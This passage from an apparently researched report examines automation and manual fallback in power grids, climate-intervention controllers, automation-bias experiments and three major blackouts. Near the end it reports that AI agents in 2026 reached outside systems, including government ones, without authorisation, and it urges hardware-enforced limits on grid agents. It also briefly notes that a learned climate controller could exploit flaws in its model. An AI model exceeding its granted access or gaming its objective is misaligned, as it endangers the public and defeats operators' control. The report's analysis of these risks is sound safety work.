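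Speed may improve with newer models, since LLaMA2 was already old when the study came out. *Power system operational reliability evaluation* (2026) reports a language model that looks up the relevant grid rules before judging whether a situation complies. In tests using simulations and real operating data from the Guangdong grid in southern China, it took 5.6 to 7 seconds per question and was right 90% of the time on average. Seven seconds is fast enough for planning the next day's schedule, but too slow for a grid that may have only two to four seconds before equipment starts to disconnect customers. A dispatcher who asked 50 questions in a shift would get about five wrong answers, and nothing would show which ones they were.

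Some researchers use the language model to write out the problem and other software to solve it. In the 2025 dispatch paper, the model turns an engineer's request into code for an optimiser. The engineer can check the limits in the code before running it, which is easier than judging a finished schedule. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) instead restrict what the model can propose. They train it to help when a company shuts off lines to prevent wildfires. It proposes which further lines to switch off so that fewer customers lose power, but it can't propose switching any back on. A mistake could still black out a neighbourhood, but it couldn't restore power to a line that was shut off to prevent a fire.

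Other papers propose a larger role for the model. *Semantic Reasoning Meets Numerical Precision* (2025) presents a group of language-model agents that correct overloads and similar faults on standard test grids by changing switches, using batteries and cutting demand. It recommends autonomous operation when a rapid response is needed, which is where GAIA was weakest. In *Large Language Model-based power dispatch agent* (2026), Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on GAIA, propose a dispatch agent that plans, remembers and acts. The Guangdong Power Grid Company paid for part of the work, so at least one large operator is interested. However, the paper is a proposal rather than a trial, and it calls the framework and key capabilities of such agents unclear. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review of the field, finds systemic failure modes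 that appear once such agents connect to critical grid functions.

### Controlling the temperature of a simulated planet

No government is known to use AI to control the climate. The closest existing practice is cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground stations release particles into existing clouds to encourage rain or snow. AI could help choose which clouds to seed, but this would be a forecasting task, and the effects of seeding are local and last no longer than the cloud. If the software failed, a meteorologist could choose the clouds instead.

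Control of the whole planet's temperature exists only in climate models. Modellers have studied stratospheric aerosol injection more than any other method. Aircraft would release a gas or fine particles high in the atmosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in the same way for a year or two. The particles would offset part of the warming but leave the greenhouse gases that cause it in the air.

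Nobody knows in advance exactly how much to inject, so modellers often let a feedback controller set the dose in the simulation. It is a control loop like the one for the town's water tank, except that it may run once a year. A common form is

dose = A × error + B × (sum of all errors so far),

where the error is how far the temperature is above its target. Engineers call the first part the proportional term and the second the integral term. In the following invented example, A is 10 and B is 5, and the dose is in millions of tonnes a year.

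| Year | Error | Proportional term | Integral term | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2°C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.1°C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0°C | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proportional term responds to this year's temperature. On its own, it would stop the injections in the third year because they had worked, and the warming would return. The integral term adds up the earlier errors, which keeps the injections going. If A is too large, the controller reacts to every unusually hot or cold year, although most of these have natural causes and pass without intervention.

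A controller that held only the global average temperature steady could let the Arctic warm while the tropics cooled. Modellers therefore also have it hold steady the temperature differences between the northern and southern hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. Winds in the stratosphere carry much of the injected particles towards the nearer pole, so particles released north of the equator mostly cool the north. By dividing the particles among two injection sites in each hemisphere, one closer to the equator and one farther away, the controller can cool the north more than the south, or the high latitudes more than the tropics.

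All of this is rule-based automation. The dose is simple enough to work out by hand. Choosing the targets is harder, and that choice would decide whose climate the programme served. Reinforcement learning could do the same job and look for injection patterns that a simple equation would miss, such as ones that protect rainfall as well as temperature. It would have the same problems as the grid controllers, but more severely. Climate models run slowly, so the controller would get less training. It might also learn to exploit a flaw in the model, and on the real planet it could take years to distinguish the resulting error from ordinary weather.

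### If the injections stopped

The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would therefore appear much faster than the greenhouse gases originally caused it. Climate researchers call this termination shock.

A very simple model shows the timing. Suppose the particles hide 1°C of warming and on average stay up for one year, and the planet's surface takes about five years to respond. Then, t years after the last injection,

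warming = 1°C × [1 − (5e^(−t/5) − e^(−t)) / 4].

| Time since injections stopped | Particles left | Warming so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | Less than 0.01°C |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.07°C |
| 2 years | 14% | 0.20°C |
| 5 years | 1% | 0.54°C |
| 10 years | Almost none | 0.83°C |

At a steady 0.2°C per decade, the same 0.83°C of warming would take about 40 years. The faster warming would require farmers and wildlife to adapt four times as fast. The model leaves out slower ocean responses, which last much longer, so the actual warming curve would have a different shape and a longer tail.

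The first row of the table contains the best argument against treating termination shock as inevitable. A programme could stop for a few months with hardly any effect, which is ample time to repair aircraft or bring in others. With spare aircraft, a second supply of material and several countries able to take over, it would have a manual fallback, and its operators would have far more time to act than the crew of the Maeslant barrier ever has. A government that wanted to end the programme could also phase it out. Reducing the dose evenly over 50 years would add about 0.2°C per decade to any continuing warming.

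Backup capacity works only if the cause of the interruption leaves it intact. A broken aircraft factory might stop one country's flights, but a world war or a collapse of the world economy could stop every country's. Spare aircraft also don't help if the governments that own them disagree about whether to resume flights.

The size of the shock depends on how much warming the particles offset, which officials could misjudge because the controller keeps the temperature on target. If emissions continue, the controller's integral term keeps raising the dose. After 30 years of emissions that would have caused 0.2°C of warming per decade, the particles would offset another 0.6°C, although the temperature record would look the same as in the first year. A government that monitored only the temperature would not notice its growing dependence. It would have to monitor the dose, and could set a maximum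 that the controller may not exceed without a new political decision.

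## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

A dispatcher who approves a command, a police officer who compares two faces and the operating team at the Maeslant barrier are all there to notice when the software is wrong and then do the work better than it did. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people worse at both.

### The ironies of automation

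Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants. Designers often automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, but they can only automate the parts they understand, so the operator has to do the rest. At the town's water tank, software would run the pump on ordinary days, and the keeper would take over when a sensor sticks just as a pipe bursts. The keeper would then have to do the hardest part of the job without any practice to prepare for it.

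Skilled operators move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it swing back and forth around the target. Because this skill fades without use, someone who has only watched the screens for years may be a beginner again. If they take over and a water level, for example, starts to swing, they may not know whether the equipment is faulty or their last adjustment was a mistake.

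Knowledge of the plant has the same weakness, since people build it by making decisions and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

Even an expert needs time to learn what a system is doing before taking over. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which someone who takes over in an emergency cannot do.

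Watching for rare faults is also close to impossible. Experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect the faults, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

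If a computer processes more factors than its human supervisor can, and does so faster, the supervisor can't check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet the designers may have brought in the computer because they did not trust human judgment on that question.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure how often supervisors fail. Later experiments did.

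### Silent alarms and false instructions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) calls it the first to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the set-up in detail.

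Eighty students each spent just over an hour on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. In 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

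| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid showed both kinds of automation bias. They missed events (errors of omission) and followed false instructions (errors of commission). They still did better overall because the aid was usually right.

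Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. The aided students did about 13 percentage points better than the others when the aid was right and 52 points worse when it was wrong. If x is the share of events on which it is wrong, the gains and losses cancel out when

13 × (1 − x) = 52 × x, so x = 0.2.

An aid that was wrong on fewer than one event in five would therefore help, if people kept behaving the same way and every mistake did equal harm. In a control room, the software is more likely to fail in unusual conditions, when mistakes do more harm. If mistakes made when the aid failed did ten times as much harm, the aid would have to be wrong on fewer than about one event in 40 to help.

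The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. But those who felt the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Telling staff that software is fallible may therefore achieve little, because people can know this and still stop checking.

Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today reports that in simulated flights, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had five other ways to check for a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to confirm a fire.

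Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots and found that they were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but which had not been there. If control-room staff do the same, an operator who followed a wrong recommendation may honestly but wrongly tell investigators that other instruments confirmed it. Recordings of the screens would be better evidence than the operator's memory.

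### Advice that people choose to follow

Other experiments have found people willing to ignore a computer's recommendations. *'Just like I thought'* reports a test in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Adding explanations did not change their trust.

This pattern protects people from some of the software's errors but wastes much of its advice. Suppose an officer picks the better of two streets to patrol 70% of the time, the software does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An officer who follows the software only when it agrees with them will be right 70% of the time, because the advice never changes a decision. Yet when the two disagree, the software is right 63% of the time.

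In experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, participants did not generally defer to a prediction that contradicted the other evidence. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Researchers call this selective adherence, and it can let people use a technical recommendation to justify prejudice. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. A fairer algorithm would not remove this bias, because the bias lies in which recommendations people accept.

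These results may be consistent with those from the flight simulator because the tasks were different. The students had to notice something while their hands and eyes were busy, and they had no prior opinion about whether a gauge was in the red, whereas the police officers were judging a question on which they already had views. An officer beside a camera van usually has no opinion about whether a stranger is on the watchlist, so automation bias is probably the greater risk there. Someone deciding which neighbourhood to patrol is more likely to be selective about which advice to follow.

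### Measured loss of skill

The invented water company's 20% annual loss of manual capacity was an assumption. Some of the most direct measurements of fading skill come from doctors who use AI during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The software marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them.

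*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

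The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths, but advanced ones were so rare that a substantial change could have gone undetected.

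AI may not have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the season or a change in the kinds of patients could have affected the result. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every factor that might have contributed to it.

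Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suspects that a heavier workload led doctors to miss more growths, which could happen with or without AI. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived, so the real increase may have been larger.

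Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
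|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five found them more often, and two about as often. But the Norwegian results do not rule out a modest loss. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

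Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference between the countries. When researchers measured how the doctors worked without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Perhaps people search the screen less actively while they regularly have help, then recover after it ends. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people's eyes travel less when the software is on.

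A temporary loss of skill would be much less serious for some public services than for others. A permit office could accept a few slow weeks after losing its software, but a grid operator needs the skill in the first minutes of a failure, when recovering it a month later would be of little help.

Learning with AI could also help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily have affected the comparison.

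A doctor using the AI still guides the camera, looks at the bowel and decides what to remove, whereas someone who supervises an automatic grid controller may not perform the underlying task at all. The loss of skill could therefore be larger in a control room than in either country's clinics, but the medical studies cannot show how much larger.

### When oversight makes a poor system acceptable

Requiring human review can do harm if it persuades officials to accept software they would otherwise reject. Suppose a benefits system would wrongly refuse 1,000 claims a year, and the agency assumes that its reviewers will catch 90% of the errors, leaving 100 wrong refusals. If the reviewers go along with false advice as often as the students in the flight simulator did, 650 will remain. The agency might never have bought the system if it had expected that many errors.

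Public opinion can encourage this mistake. Bainbridge expected people to keep a role in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. An official who only needs to reassure the public can assign a person to supervise the system without checking whether that person catches its errors.

The reviewer may then take the blame for errors that nobody in that position could have caught. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an opinion essay on military AI, worry instead that responsibility spreads across designers, commanders and operators until nobody can say whose decision it was. They also warn that software that filters and ranks options has partly made the decision before the operator sees them. Whether the reviewer takes the blame or it is spread among many people, those who chose a poor system may avoid responsibility for it.

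Removing the reviewers would not necessarily be better. In the benefits example, they would still prevent 350 wrong refusals, and without them an agency under pressure to save money might keep running the same software. The harm comes from relying on a catch rate that nobody has measured. Before approving a system, an agency could test its reviewers on realistic errors and use the result to estimate how many people the system will wrong. If 650 wrong refusals are too many, the agency should improve the software or not use it.

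There are also tasks where a supervisor adds little. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes that full automation is often best for rigid tasks that need no flexible judgment and where the system is unlikely to fail. A power grid's protection relay performs this kind of task. Deciding whether a family qualifies for support is different, because an unusual case may need judgment that the rules leave out.

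### Which measures help

Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students on the same simulator. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The table also includes the tests on police officers and pilots.

| Measure | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training about both kinds of error and how to avoid them | Students | Followed 2.6 of six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training; no fewer missed events |
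| Training that they must check every instruction | Students | No significant improvement |
| The word "Verify" beside every instruction | Students | No effect |
| A second crew member | Students | No effect |
| Explanations of the software's advice | Dutch police officers | No effect on trust |
| Making people accountable for their performance | Airline pilots | No significant effect |

Only specific training clearly worked, and it solved less than half the problem. Students who received it still followed 43% of the false instructions. It may have been easier for them to learn to check a visible instruction than to look for an unannounced event.

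The second crew members might have caught more errors if Skitka had not also given them 75 multiplication problems to work on. But many real control rooms would give a second person other work too, and two people can each assume that the other is watching.

Whether people feel accountable may matter more than whether managers tell them they are. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This does not show that feeling accountable made them check more, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

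Reducing supervisors' other work should help too, because checking takes effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer assistance. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. An agency that cuts staff as soon as it installs the software may leave nobody with enough time to supervise it.

Software can also display a confidence figure with each recommendation. The students knew that their aid could fail but not when, and a confidence figure could have helped them decide which recommendations to check. The figure would have to be accurate, so that recommendations marked 90% were right nine times in ten. It would not help with events the software had missed.

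Bainbridge preferred displays that expose faults early. If the town's tank leaks, for example, the controller will run the pump longer to maintain the water level, and the screen will look normal until the pump can no longer keep up. A display of the pump's running hours would reveal the leak much sooner. She also argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

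Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach operators how a plant behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Because no simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, operators should also practise general ways of solving problems. The case for regular practice rests largely on what researchers know about memory and motor skills. The experiments with students and pilots did not test regular practice, and the Norwegian doctors' return to unaided work shows only that their skill largely survived.

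Managers who want to keep supervisors alert could plant errors in the live system, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting it. Military personnel who handle missile warnings face a similar problem after too many false alarms. Planting errors in training sessions or in copies of old cases would be safer, because operators would not have to wonder whether a live alarm is a test.

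Operators also need more practice as a system improves. They learn from their normal work when alarms are frequent, but learn almost nothing from supervising a nearly perfect system. The most reliable systems may therefore need the largest training budgets.

### An hour in the laboratory and ten years at work

In the first simulator experiment, the aid was wrong on 12% of events. An automated grid controller that failed that often would not stay in service for long. Real supervisors may go months without seeing a serious error, which probably makes them less watchful than the students. But professionals know their equipment, have alarms and colleagues to help, and may lose their jobs or endanger lives if they stop paying attention. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

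The students had also only learned the task that day, so the experiment measured attention and not the gradual loss of expertise. The colonoscopy studies come closer to measuring that loss, but the Polish one compared periods of only three months. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, but over three years doctors may improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

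These experiments don't show what happens when people who have never done a job by hand replace those who have. Retraining a former pump-keeper may take a few days, because old knowledge can come back. A new recruit would have to learn the whole job, perhaps from a colleague who has only watched the automated system do it.

A utility with several control rooms could study this without waiting for an accident. It could randomly assign half its operators to run a realistic simulator by hand for an hour a week, and test every operator once a year on faults they had not seen before. Comparing the two groups' results would show whether practice preserves skill. To learn what happens to newcomers, the utility would have to continue the tests until some operators had never worked without the software.

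## What investigations of failures show about manual fallback

Accidents show how a whole organisation responds when automation fails, which hour-long experiments on supervisors cannot do. Investigators have described three large power failures in enough detail to show whether people could take over. In Ohio in 2003, operators still had working controls but did not know they needed to step in. In Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power by hand within hours. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, the grid collapsed faster than anyone could act, and people then spent most of a day restarting it.

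### Ohio, 2003: an afternoon without alarms

On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand and lasted up to four days in parts of the United States. It began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company whose alarm software had failed that afternoon.

Grid operators cannot watch every reading, so they rely on software to sound an alarm when a line disconnects or a voltage leaves its normal range. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it until they overflowed the space set aside for them. The company had no alarm to warn operators that the program had stopped working.

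| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring power company, phones about a line that has briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and its programs move to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server and believe they have fixed it |
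| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third does the same |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the screens are not updating |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects, and the failure starts to spread across the region |

Control room operators worked without alarms for 88 minutes before any of them reported the problem. One operator's log includes a note about the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it at the time or added it later.

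For most of this period, FirstEnergy had a manual fallback. The rest of the system still collected valid data, and operators could still control the grid. If they had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the screens one by one. This would have been slow, especially when both servers were down and a screen could take 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. But the first major line stayed in service for 51 minutes after the alarms stopped.

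The failing servers automatically paged the technicians, who did not tell the control room operators. After the restart, the technicians checked that every program was running. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in again.

The stalled program moved unchanged onto the backup server and crashed it 13 minutes later. A backup computer protects a utility from hardware failure, but not from a fault in a program that both computers run.

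#### What the phone calls could have told them

The operators also received information by phone. AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm that the line had disconnected earlier. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he saw no problem, since he had received no alarms. Staff at a nuclear plant reported voltage spikes. At about 15:35 the operators began to suspect that something was wrong, but one thought it must be "somebody else's problem".

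During NORAD's false alarms, officers doubted the warnings because their other data did not support them. The Ohio operators, in contrast, doubted accurate information because their screens showed no alarms. Skitka's students made a similar error when they missed events that their aid did not flag.

Automation bias only partly explains the failure. The control room also made it hard to put the clues together. The operators rarely passed on what callers had told them. One worked across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log. The room also lacked the large wall map of the grid that many control rooms have, which might have shown the missing lines.

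The server failures also stopped FirstEnergy's automatic generation control twice, for about a quarter of an hour each time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that this contributed to the blackout. The grid kept running during these brief losses of software that controlled it directly, but the operators failed to manage it without software that only gave them information. A utility that reserves its strictest tests for software that controls equipment could overlook equally important software that only informs operators.

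#### Would earlier warning have been enough?

After the first major line disconnected at 15:05, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under industry rules to ensure the grid could withstand the loss of another. One option was to deliberately cut power to some customers. The investigators simulated cutting 500 and 1,000 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. They doubted that this would have saved the third line, which was already touching a tree, but concluded that it would have kept the fourth in service. Even the larger cut would have been less than 2% of the demand lost in the blackout.

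FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to make the cut, but they might still have struggled to do it in time because they could disconnect only a few groups of customers remotely. The company would have had to send staff out to switch off the rest.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames decisions by people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. Good evidence supports this view. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, its control software had not had a major update since 1998, and the company had let trees grow into its lines. But NERC's own reliability standards did not cover keeping trees away from lines. Better tree trimming would probably have prevented this blackout, but FirstEnergy's alarms could still have stopped without anyone noticing.

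### Ukraine, 2015: restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with staff, the attackers used remote-access software to open circuit breakers. The companies believed the attackers had obtained genuine passwords beforehand.

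The attackers also tried to stop the companies from recovering. They erased files on control computers, disabled devices that connected the control rooms to substations, and scheduled the servers' backup power to switch off. In one case, they made thousands of calls to a call centre so customers could not report the outage, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). SANS trains cybersecurity specialists, and E-ISAC helps North American power companies share security warnings.

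A circuit breaker is a large switch, and these could still be operated by hand. Crews went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers. SANS reports that all three companies restored service within three to six hours, while the control software was still infected. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three, lost 30 substations from about 15:30 and had reconnected all its customers by 18:56.

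The speed of this kind of recovery depends on how many trained people a company can send out. If a crew takes one hour to reach and reconnect a substation, ten crews could restore 30 substations in three hours, but three crews would need ten hours. A company that can operate every breaker from its control room may see the other seven crews as an unnecessary expense.

#### Could a more automated grid have recovered faster?

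SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their networks manually. This is an expert judgment, since nobody carried out the same attack on two utilities with different levels of automation. It is plausible because a more automated utility may have fewer crews, staff with less practice at switching by hand, and some equipment without manual controls.

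Automation usually has the advantage in ordinary faults. If a tree brings down a line, automatic switches can reroute power faster than a crew can drive to the site. In Ukraine, however, the attackers set out to disable the equipment that an automated recovery would have needed. A highly automated grid could therefore recover faster than the Ukrainian grids from a storm but more slowly from an attack on its control system.

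Automation also made the Ukrainian companies easier to attack. SANS and E-ISAC consider them attractive targets because their control systems could open breakers at many substations remotely. After attackers cut off customers this way, the companies still had enough manual capacity to reconnect them.

Two months after restoring power, all three companies were still operating under constraints. A local distribution network can keep supplying electricity without SCADA as long as nothing changes, and SANS mentions many cases in which companies lost SCADA without an outage. But without SCADA, staff cannot see or respond to the next fault from the control room. A company that tested its fallback in calm weather could therefore overestimate how well it would manage during a storm.

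The attack was also small compared with the other two failures. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on Ukraine's power system as low because it affected few of the country's customers. Crews who can reconnect 225,000 customers in an evening might need much longer for several million, especially if roads and telephones had also failed.

The evidence that the outage was deliberate is strong. The US team that visited Ukraine could not examine the technical evidence independently, but the interviews and documents supported one another. SANS and E-ISAC report that SANS was sceptical at first, because companies often blame malicious software for ordinary faults, but was persuaded by evidence including samples of the software and interviews with operators who had been on duty.

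### Spain and Portugal, 2025: too fast for people

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of causes. The main problem was voltage. Power stations disconnect themselves if voltage passes a limit, because voltage that is too high can damage equipment.

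Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and lines without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish power stations were absorbing it that morning, which led to a vicious circle:

1. The voltage rose, and some power stations disconnected to protect themselves.
2. They stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further.
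3. The higher voltage made more power stations disconnect.

The first large group of generators, near Granada, disconnected at 12:32:57. Spain lost 2,000 MW in three steps within about 20 seconds, and its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco within 24 seconds.

Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which might have helped. Operators connected and disconnected them by hand, and had disconnected some shortly before the blackout, when swings in the grid temporarily pushed the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Operators had no time to connect the rest because they had to decide what to do and then carry out each switching operation.

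According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, manual control was therefore one of the weaknesses, and the panel recommends that grid operators automate their reactors. This would require only a written rule that connects a reactor when the voltage exceeds a certain level, not AI.

Automation did not save the grid either, even though automatic systems can respond within a fraction of a second. Both countries had systems that automatically cut off customers in an emergency, and these worked as designed. But they were designed mainly for a shortage of power, and this emergency began with high voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

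#### Was AI to blame?

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the final report, lists causes including poor voltage control, swings in the grid, and power stations that reduced their output or disconnected. None of the causes it lists involves AI.

The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects two common explanations: too much renewable energy and too few heavy spinning generators. The panel calculated that Spain and Portugal would still have lost step with the rest of Europe even if the grid had stored much more energy in such machines. Renewable power stations did contribute, because many used a fixed setting that did not respond to voltage. They could have helped control it, but Spanish rules did not require them to. Spain's grid operator had already noticed this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

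#### Restarting two countries

Once the grid was down, the response required less speed and more human involvement. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so operators began with a few that can start on their own, a procedure called a black start. They gradually connected customers and other power stations to these, and also brought in power from France and Morocco.

Several of the black starts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore these regions from neighbouring ones. Power Magazine reports that voice links failed at local distributors and power stations, although the main grid operators' links still worked. Solar panels that operators could not control made the small restarted areas unstable. Manual fallback can therefore depend on voice links, and newer equipment such as solar panels can make it harder.

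Portugal's grid was fully back just under 12 hours after the blackout. In Spain, every substation on the main network had power again by 04:00 the next day, about 15 and a half hours after the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

The panel recommends realistic tests of black starts at least every three years, joint training for the organisations involved, and voice links that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. The tests would help to show which power stations can start on their own, but the recommendations are voluntary, so the tests may not happen.

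The blackout also disrupted trains, traffic lights and telecommunications. Each service may have a fallback that works when it fails alone, but if several fail at once, their fallbacks may together need more police officers, fuel or working telephones than the country has. A government that rehearses one failure at a time would not discover this shortage.

### Comparing the failures, and what carries over to AI

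| | Ohio, 2003 | Ukraine, 2015 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Overgrown trees, failed alarm software and poor preparation | Attackers opened breakers remotely | Poor control of rising voltage |
| Time to notice | 88 minutes for the alarm failure | Unclear | Too little time to act: 24 seconds from the first large loss to separation |
| Time to recover | Up to four days in parts of the United States | Three to six hours | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 or more in Spain |
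| Role of manual work | Possible at first, but operators did not know they needed it | Restored the power | Too slow to prevent the collapse, essential for restarting |

These failures show what operators would need if a learned controller failed, but not how often that would happen, because none of them began with such a controller.

Failures could be harder to notice with AI. FirstEnergy could have used a separate program to send the alarm system a harmless test event every minute and alert the staff if no alarm followed. This would have exposed the frozen software within a minute or two. A learned model that has drifted would pass such a test because it still answers promptly, even though its answers are wrong. A utility would also have to give the model cases with known answers and check the results. The utility should keep these cases separate from live data, as NORAD learned from its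 test messages.

The backup server's failure also suggests that a simple controller with written rules would be a better backup for a learned controller than a second copy would, even if the simple controller ran the grid less efficiently.

A learned controller may take longer to repair than FirstEnergy's alarm system. On the evening of the blackout, FirstEnergy and its supplier worked out that a complete restart would clear the alarm fault. A restart would not fix a learned controller that misjudges an unusual situation, because the controller would misjudge the same situation again. Engineers would have to take it out of service or retrain it, which could take weeks, and the utility would need another way to run the network in the meantime.

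A grid can collapse in 24 seconds, so the fallback has to be automatic at first. People can then take over the slower work of restoring power.

A utility that lets an AI agent control equipment can't assume that the agent will stay within the access it was given. In 2026, AI developers reported that their own agents had reached outside systems, including government systems, without authorisation. This risk is closer to the Ukrainian attack than to a software fault. After that attack, CISA advised companies to plan for a control system that actively works against safe operation. For an agent that can open breakers, such a plan would include limits enforced by separate equipment, a switch at each substation that blocks remote commands, and enough crews to reach those switches.

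## What inventories, contracts and laws show about dependence

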